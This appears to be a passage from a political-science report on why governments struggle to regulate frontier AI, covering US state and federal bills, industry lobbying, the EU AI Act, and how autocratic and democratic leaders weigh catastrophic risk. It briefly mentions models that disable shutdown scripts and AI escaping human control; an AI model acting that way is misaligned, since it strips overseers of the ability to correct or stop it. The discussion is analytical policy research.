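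Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may distrust preventive spending, because they can't easily tell whether a politician sees a real danger or is wasting money or helping friends. Relief spending is easier to judge because voters can see for themselves that a flooded town needs help.

This problem is severe for AI. If a president halts a model that would have killed a million people, those people will never know they were saved, while the company's workers and shareholders will know exactly what they lost. The president's opponents can call the halt a false alarm, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.

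### California's first attempt and its second

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did some academics and several Democratic members of Congress from California. Anthropic said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

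California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

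Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Like SB 1047, the version New York's legislature first passed barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither state's final law includes that ban.

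In both states, the governor alone was able to delay or weaken the law, and industry pressure probably contributed. Outsiders can't tell how much, because governors could give the same public explanation whether lobbyists had persuaded or frightened them. Newsom's stated reason had some merit, but it can't have been his whole objection, because SB 53, which he signed, also applies only to the largest models.

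### Attempts to override state law

A company that dislikes 50 sets of state rules can ask Congress to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't itself cancel a state law.

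The next proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

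On July 23, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill provides for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties would grow with the developer's size, and uniform national standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

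Senators then began working on stronger legislation. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators' draft would have given companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but it would also have overridden state AI laws. That same week, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

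The override divided people who agreed that federal rules were needed. In a letter to the Senate that month, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 20 organizations asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A federal law that requires annual audits but cancels SB 53 might leave the public better or worse off, depending on how good the audits are.

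### The White House Accord

A president can avoid Congress by asking companies to make promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of several companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

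Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected to appoint about ten people to oversee it. According to its text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Basu (2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord took effect at once, which no bill in Congress could have done, but a company can break it without breaking the law. The Associated Press notes that the companies already took, or had earlier committed to, some of the promised measures. Anthropic gave the problem of acting alone as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A shared accord could in principle solve this problem, but only if each company believes that the others are keeping to it.

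A US president can reverse a predecessor's executive actions without Congress. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### What the election money achieved

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Brockman and his wife. It aimed to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

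Figures published after the vote appear in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| Spending in the 2026 elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Public First, for Alex Bores | About $15 million |
| Leading the Future, in the general election | About $10 million |

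The $79 million excludes state elections, but Chenoweth (2026) found in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides spent money on those too. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left.

More than a quarter of the $79 million went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was running. He lost, although Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future got rid of a candidate it disliked without electing one who shared its views.

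Afterwards the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future made an exception in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined figure of $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs and concludes that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

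These results don't show that the money was wasted. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost with or without the AI industry's help. Spending on safe seats can't change who wins, but it may give lobbyists access to the winners. Legislators who remember the $8.1 million spent against Bores may also choose to work on issues such as housing instead of AI, which election results wouldn't show. But members of Congress proposed stricter AI bills after the Bores race than before it, so the spending can't have deterred all of them.

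The spending also only partly fits Olson's theory. He would expect the industry to organize and the public not to. But in 2026 the industry was divided, and the best-funded advocates of regulation depended heavily on one of the companies they wanted to regulate. Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

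### What voters want

Most Americans favor regulating AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58 percent worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 21 percent that it would go too far. A poll in late 2026 by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

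People who tell pollsters they favor regulation may still vote on prices or immigration. The midterms offered better evidence that AI can move votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centers helped Democrats in key races, and that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But data centers are visible to the people who live near them, and many of those people worry about electricity bills or jobs. A politician could satisfy them by blocking construction nearby, without considering what the AI models can do.

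### Two kinds of capture

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing a weak law would leave no political appetite for a stronger one.

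A month later Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a much stricter plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside tests, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

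David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means that a regulator or legislature serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Most people associate it with rules that are too weak, which Hashim was criticizing, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that shut out its rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out.

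The charge of self-interest is more plausible for some parts of Amodei's plan than for others. Fixed costs favor large companies. A team of 100 people to handle audits is a small expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up, unless the law exempts small developers as SB 53 does. If officials have to approve risky training, the companies they already know may also get permission more easily. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would delay the leading company first, and competitors could use those two or three months to catch up.

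A rule can also help the company that proposed it and still make people safer. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe should therefore judge a rule by whether it would stop a dangerous model, and treat any harm to competition as a side effect to reduce. Lobbying that weakens rules usually adds more to catastrophic risk than lobbying for rules that shut out rivals. Shutting out rivals makes AI more expensive and concentrates power in a few companies, but it leaves fewer developers for the government to watch.

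### Three bills in December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious proposals for governing frontier models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference | Status on December 5, 2026 |
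|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan's new version, without Obernolte's formal support |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards; possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |

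None of the three would override stronger state laws, although every major proposal as recently as September would have. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling." Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that it left room for her state, Utah, to set safeguards.

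Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, as happened to Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to keep people meaningfully in charge of AI research, so it could in effect ban research that AI carries out alone. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of the duties it places on companies would begin in September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

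All three bills are a long way from becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Its sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto their bills, and they would need Republican votes to override him.

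The White House is moving faster with its voluntary approach. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies that comply will have auditors before any of the three bills could have required them, but they will choose their own auditors.

### The European Union

The EU shows that a democracy can pass a comprehensive AI law even when many governments are involved. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it took effect in August 2024. No single member government could veto the Act, because the Council, where the governments vote, needed the support of only 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A majority of the European Parliament also had to agree.

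The slow passage of the EU AI Act helped in one respect. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The law was still being negotiated when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so lawmakers had time to add some. A year later France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral, but the final law included them.

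Companies kept lobbying after the law passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the law for two years. That November the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems were due to begin. Those duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

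The postponement matters less for catastrophic risk than it sounds, because "high-risk" in the Act mostly means uses such as sorting job applications or approving loans, along with AI in products such as medical devices. The separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place. Companies also had some good reasons to ask for more time, since the technical standards they needed were late. But the episode still shows that lobbying continues after a law passes, and that an industry can win back some of what it lost once most of the public has stopped paying attention.

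### When gridlock protects safety rules

The obstacles that kept Congress from regulating AI also kept it from blocking state AI laws. If the House alone could have made law in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might have been unenforceable until 2035. Veto players make existing policy harder to change, so they harm safety most when there are no rules and help most once good rules exist.

State governments also reduced the harm from gridlock in Washington. California can regulate most of the important American developers because they are based there or sell to its residents, and its law gave Congress a template. But a state can't negotiate with China, and it has no access to classified intelligence about what foreign models can do.

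Fear can shorten the usual delays. By 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation had long been stuck in Congress. That July, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, and that one cautious official, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a stronger law within three months. The United States had largely escaped the disaster, so legislators were learning from a near miss.

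The summer of 2026 similarly changed what members of Congress were willing to propose. In June, the leading bipartisan draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years. By December, it had three successors. Two would let the government block a model while leaving stronger state laws in place, and the third would require approval before release. None of these proposals has become law yet, and the alarm may fade if the next few months are quiet.

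### Capture and gridlock in autocracies

Autocracies have lobbying too, though it usually happens inside the state. For years China's state oil companies dominated the committee that set the country's fuel standards and resisted paying for cleaner fuel while smog covered the cities. In February 2015 the journalist Chai Jing described this in *Under the Dome*, a documentary that drew more than 100 million views within days. Censors removed it from Chinese websites about a week after its release.

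Companies can capture local officials as well. In August 2008 the dairy company Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang, where it was a major employer, that its milk powder was contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. The city did not inform the province for more than a month. Sanlu's part-owner in New Zealand told its own government, which told Beijing. About 300,000 infants fell ill and six died.

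Chinese cities now compete for AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing power, so their officials have similar reasons to protect a local developer. The central government can overrule a city once it knows what is happening, as it did with Sanlu.

One-party rule does not always remove gridlock either. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described ministries and provinces that could delay one another's projects for years because none could give orders to the others. China's cabinet included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan. Top leaders can break such deadlocks when they care enough, which gives them an advantage over an American president facing a hostile Senate. However, they can attend to only a few issues at a time.

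Citizens of a democracy are better able to fight capture. Super PACs must report what they spend, so New Yorkers could find out that an industry network had spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores. No public record shows what a Chinese developer has offered a provincial official, and a journalist who pieced it together might have her work taken down as quickly as Chai's film was.

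## Leaders' incentives and willingness to take risks

A leader who knows an AI model is dangerous and has the power to stop it may still prefer to let it run. The model could make his country richer or his army stronger, and most of the people it endangers may have no say in whether he stays in office. How much their safety matters to him depends partly on whose support he needs and how long he expects to rule.

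### Selectorate theory

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) assume that rulers mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the people whose support he needs to stay in power. He can keep the coalition loyal with private rewards, such as contracts and well-paid posts, or with public goods, which benefit everyone and which include safety from an AI disaster.

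Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend. If he spends them on AI safety, everyone in the country gains 1 unit. If he spends them on private rewards, each of his W key supporters gains 100/W units.

| Key supporters (W) | Private reward for each | Value of safety to each | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | Private rewards |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | Safety |

Suppose the supporters a leader needs to stay in power prefer safety to private payments only if there are more than 100 of them. A dictator who depends on 20 generals and party bosses will pay them rather than spend the money on safety. A president who needs tens of millions of votes can offer each voter almost nothing privately, so she does better by keeping the country safe. This holds only if voters give her credit for it, and they rarely give credit for prevention.

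Small coalitions also give supporters good reason to stay loyal even when policy is going badly. If the ruler needs only 20 people out of a selectorate of millions, a supporter who abandons him will probably not be among the 20 whom the next ruler picks.

The theory is hard to apply to a real autocracy because outsiders can only guess the size of the winning coalition. After China's 2022 party congress, the Politburo had 24 members and the Central Committee had 205 full members. If Xi Jinping needs only the Politburo's support, each supporter in the example would get about 4.2 units, so Xi would neglect safety. If he needs the support of the whole Central Committee, each would get about 0.5 units, and he would choose safety.

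Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory with an index of coalition size, built largely from the same components as common measures of democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the statistical method exaggerated the importance of coalition size, and that many of the results disappeared once they controlled for democracy in the usual way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied with new tests that they thought supported the theory. The dispute is about whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy explains the results.

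### When the danger includes the ruler

A ruler can neglect the public water supply because he has his own. He has no such alternative if an AI disaster kills everyone.

Suppose that continuing a risky project brings a ruler private gains of 5 units, and that he values his life at 1,000. He should stop the project if

chance that it kills him × 1,000 > 5

which means any chance above 0.5 percent. The number of supporters doesn't appear in the formula, so an elected president with the same gains who values her life equally would stop at the same point. The two may still act differently if they disagree about the danger. Someone who believes the chance is 1 percent stops, and someone who believes it is 0.1 percent carries on.

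Selectorate theory is more useful for catastrophes that the ruler would survive. A ruler with his own doctors and first access to any vaccine would probably survive an engineered virus that killed two million people. Many AI misuse scenarios are of this kind, and they are the ones that an autocrat with few key supporters has the most reason to neglect. Loss of control over AI is more likely to endanger the ruler too.

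### Which autocracies start military disputes

Wars are a better guide than budgets to how rulers treat risk, because a ruler who starts a war risks many lives and sometimes his own. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks examined which autocracies start wars most often. She sorted them by whether insiders can restrain or remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge.

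| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | Machine (the Soviet Union after Stalin) | Junta (Argentina, 1976–83) |
| Nobody can easily remove him | Boss (Stalin) | Strongman (Idi Amin in Uganda) |

Weeks classified each regime using country specialists' answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. Barbara Geddes had collected these answers. Weeks then estimated how likely one state was to start a militarized dispute with another in each year from 1946 to 1999, counting threats and shows of force as well as attacks. Her estimates accounted for other influences, including military power, alliances and distance.

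Machines were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, but juntas, bosses and strongmen all were. A simple comparison between democracies and autocracies would have hidden this difference among autocracies. However, most pairs of states have no dispute in most years, so even a ruler several times as likely as usual to start one will not do so against a given neighbor in most years.

Weeks's explanation is that a lost war could end the careers of senior officials in a party machine, and that these officials can act together against a reckless leader. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office, and their complaints included the risks he had run in the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody had been able to remove Stalin. Officers in a junta can also remove their leader, but they are more willing than civilians to see force as a solution.

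Personalist rulers may also be unusually willing to take risks, because the way they reach power selects for it. If 100 ambitious men each take four gambles at even odds, and a single loss ends a career, about six will win all four. Those six may credit their own judgment rather than luck.

Part of the link between strongman rule and disputes could come from dangerous neighborhoods, which can both help a strongman take over and produce more disputes. The dispute records also contain many errors, according to *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) Dataset, 1816–2001* (Gibler, Miller and Little, 2016).

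This result may not carry over to AI. Party officials know from history what a lost war would do to them, but none of them has lived through an AI catastrophe. They may think falling behind a foreign rival is the more reckless choice, and punish a leader who halts a promising model. An institutionalized autocracy would then be as cautious as a democracy about war but quite incautious about AI, and the democracy could be incautious about AI too.

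### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because a government that builds them takes on a new danger in exchange for power. Earlier statistical studies found little connection between regime type and the decision to seek them. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks suspected this was because researchers had grouped all autocracies together. In *Making It Personal* (2014), they separated out personalist dictatorships and estimated how likely each state was to begin pursuing a bomb, controlling for factors such as wealth and rivalries. Personalist regimes were substantially more likely to do so than other regimes, and this held when they used different start dates for the programs.

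They argue that a personalist ruler has more to gain from nuclear weapons and fewer people who can talk him out of pursuing them. He fears foreign invasion because he could be killed if he loses power. He may also have weakened his own army to prevent a coup, and nuclear weapons can make up for that. A ruler who distrusts his generals could want military AI for similar reasons, particularly if it takes orders only from him.

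Fewer than 25 states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so the estimate depends on a handful of personalist regimes, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Reclassifying two or three countries could change the estimate a good deal. Democracies have also taken this risk. The United States built the first bomb, and Britain, France, Israel and India later built their own.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces Iraq's and Libya's failures to build nuclear weapons largely to weak state institutions, which made it hard for their leaders to manage the programs. Personalist rulers may therefore be more eager for dangerous technology but worse at developing it. Being worse at development offers less protection with AI, because a ruler whose engineers can't build a frontier model may be able to download one.

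### Time horizons

In "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who robs the same people every year. The stationary bandit gains when his victims prosper, so he takes only part of what they produce and may even protect them from other bandits. Likewise, a dictator who expects to rule for decades has more reason to govern well, and less reason to grab what he can, than one who expects to fall next year.

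The same logic applies to prevention. Suppose a safety measure takes 3 units of benefit from the ruler now and gives him 1 unit in each later year he is still in power. If his chance of staying in power each year is s, he can expect s / (1 − s) more years in power.

| Ruler | Later years in power | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure autocrat, 95 percent chance of surviving each year | 19 | +16 |
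| Insecure autocrat, 60 percent chance | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| President with two years left and no reelection | 2 | −1 |

Only the secure autocrat pays for the measure. The president would too if she cared enough about her party's future or her reputation. In many democracies, a leader can also hope for several more terms. Olson also thought autocracies have trouble with the long run because nobody can be sure what will happen when the dictator dies. He expected people's rights to last across generations only in secure democracies.

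An insecure ruler may seek risk as well as neglect safety. If he expects rebels or a foreign army to kill him within a year, a military AI system with a 20 percent chance of saving him could look attractive even if it also had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because he already expects to lose most of what a catastrophe would take from him. Elected leaders facing defeat can gamble too, but most can expect a safe retirement.

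Chinese climate policy is some evidence that a secure autocracy can act on slow dangers. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers truly believe in the danger of climate change. He reasons that if they cared only about energy security, they would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of. But clean energy also gave China a huge export industry. Slowing down AI would mean giving up growth, at least for a while, with no comparable reward.

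Time horizons matter less if the danger is close. A catastrophe two years away falls within the current terms of most elected leaders, and the secure autocrat's extra 17 years in power give him no additional reason to prevent it.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar steps. Amodei recognized that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible," according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), and asked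 Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

Two Chinese ministries rejected the proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI." On September 14 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition." Chinese analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times accused the American companies of trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. The analysts noted that Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market had become public the day before the essay appeared.

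These rejections are weak evidence of how autocrats treat catastrophic risk, because a democratic government in China's position would also have had good reasons to refuse. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If both countries halved their speed, the Chinese would need a year to reach where the Americans are today, and chip controls would make the wait longer. Someone who feared AI as much as Amodei does could still turn down that offer. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing, told The Guardian that the Chinese government and Amodei have more in common on the dangers than people might assume.

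An essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is more informative, since he wrote it largely for Chinese officials. It appeared on September 13, one day after Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, reports that Chen described six categories of risk, starting with political security. He worried that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up conflict, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

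China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists the other risks as cyberattacks, leaks of sensitive data, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that lag behind AI, and changes in warfare. That list does not include an AI system escaping its makers' control. Chen's remedies included stronger party leadership, a platform for risk monitoring and early warning, more Chinese research on chips, and faster progress on laws covering AI research and development. The essay did not propose slowing down. It called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement," as translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

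Lee treats the essay as the clearest evidence that China mainly debates political control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. That is plausible, but Chen runs an agency whose job is to protect the regime, and an official with a different job would presumably have started with a different concern. Earlier the same month, China's technical standards committee had discussed models that disable shutdown scripts. The officials who worry about such models do seem to have much less authority than the security ministry or the ministries that promote industry. Industrial policy has firm targets, including more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030.

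President Trump was no more willing to slow down. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and fears of extinction a "hoax." Before Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks, but Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

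A closed autocracy and an electoral democracy therefore gave nearly the same answer. Selectorate theory would not have predicted that, since the American president needs far more supporters than China's leader does. Rivalry between the two leading AI powers explains it better, and also fits the reaction in Europe, which has less to lose from a slowdown. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed limits on the use of AI that month.

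Both governments' language had changed somewhat by late November. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, had warned that AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article still did not call for a slowdown.

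Some of the Chinese government's advisers remain firmly against a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount," the South China Morning Post reported. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another." However, he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Those are among the systems that worry Amodei most. At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University pointed out that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, which would make Gao's proposed restrictions hard to enforce.

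### How personal power is in China and the United States

Weeks's finding about party machines is no longer reassuring about China, because Xi has dismantled much of the system that let senior party members restrain their leader.

| | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office | No limit on presidential terms since 2018; no fixed limit as party leader | Must leave in January 2029 |
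| Appointments | Filled the top party committee with allies in 2022 | Needs the Senate's consent for cabinet members and judges |
| Armed forces | Heads the party commission that commands them | Commands them, but Congress sets their budget |
| Recent defeats | None in public | Supreme Court on tariffs; Senate on state AI laws |

The commission appointed in 2022 to command China's armed forces had six members besides Xi. By January 2026, the authorities had removed or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. A leader who can do that is close to Weeks's definition of a boss, and bosses started more disputes than democracies did.

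China's ministries compete over everyday AI policy, and experts draft the safety standards. But Lee notes that these institutions all answer to the same party leadership. If Xi decided that a particular model was essential, it is hard to name an official who could safely keep objecting.

Trump has also weakened the checks on his power. In his first week back in office, he fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for wrongdoing inside government departments. V-Dem's score for Congress's constraints on the president fell sharply in 2025. But courts and elections can still check him. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used to impose tariffs did not authorize them, and in November voters gave the Democrats control of Congress.

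Trump is less constrained on AI than on tariffs because Congress has passed so few AI laws for courts to enforce. He moved from "hoax" to "joint guardrails" within about two months without needing anyone's approval, and he could move back as easily. The midterm elections were held between the two statements, so he may have been responding to voters, as an elected leader should. But Chinese officials also began to sound more alarmed over the same period, without an election, so the incidents and warnings of 2026 may have influenced both governments.

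### Fear for the regime as a reason for caution

There is a serious argument that autocrats have more reason than anyone to prevent loss of control over AI. A dictator who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, while most elected leaders who lose office return to private life. Dictators have usually spent years making sure that no general, tycoon or religious movement can challenge them, and a powerful AI system that nobody controls would be another threat to their power.

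The earlier formula can express this if we replace the chance of death with the chance of losing power. Suppose an autocrat values power at 1,000, an elected president values it at 100, and each would gain 5 from a risky project. The autocrat would accept up to a 0.5 percent chance of losing power, and the president up to 5 percent.

Chinese policy offers some support. The safety framework already covered the risk that AI might compete with humans for control, and in September 2025 officials added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as one way this could happen. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control." Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026) repeated the demand in November, but also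 called for giving industry room to experiment.

Lee asks whose control Xi means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a policy to keep AI *anquan* might be meant to stop a model from escaping human control or to stop a chatbot from giving politically awkward answers. These two goals can compete for attention. Chinese developers know they can lose their business now over a forbidden answer, and Lee thinks this makes it hard for them to prioritize distant catastrophic risks.

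Fear for the regime can also lead a leader to continue a risky AI project. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk. If Xi believed that a project had a 1 percent chance of escaping control, but that halting it would raise the chance of defeat by the United States by 3 percentage points, fear would lead him to continue it.

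A ruler would also carry on with a risky model if he believed he could always stop it later. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. A ruler who is confident that his police could manage this has less reason to fund prevention. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that either China or the United States is prepared for a real loss of control.

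The motive is probably strongest when a model is visibly disobedient, and would be much weaker when a model seems loyal and makes the ruler more secure. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. In selectorate theory, this would shrink the winning coalition. A dictator who once needed the support of 200 officers might need only 20 engineers, and he would have less reason to care about anyone else's safety. An elected president who controlled such a system could also become harder to remove, which would give her a private reason to keep building it.

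## Government powers to halt an AI model

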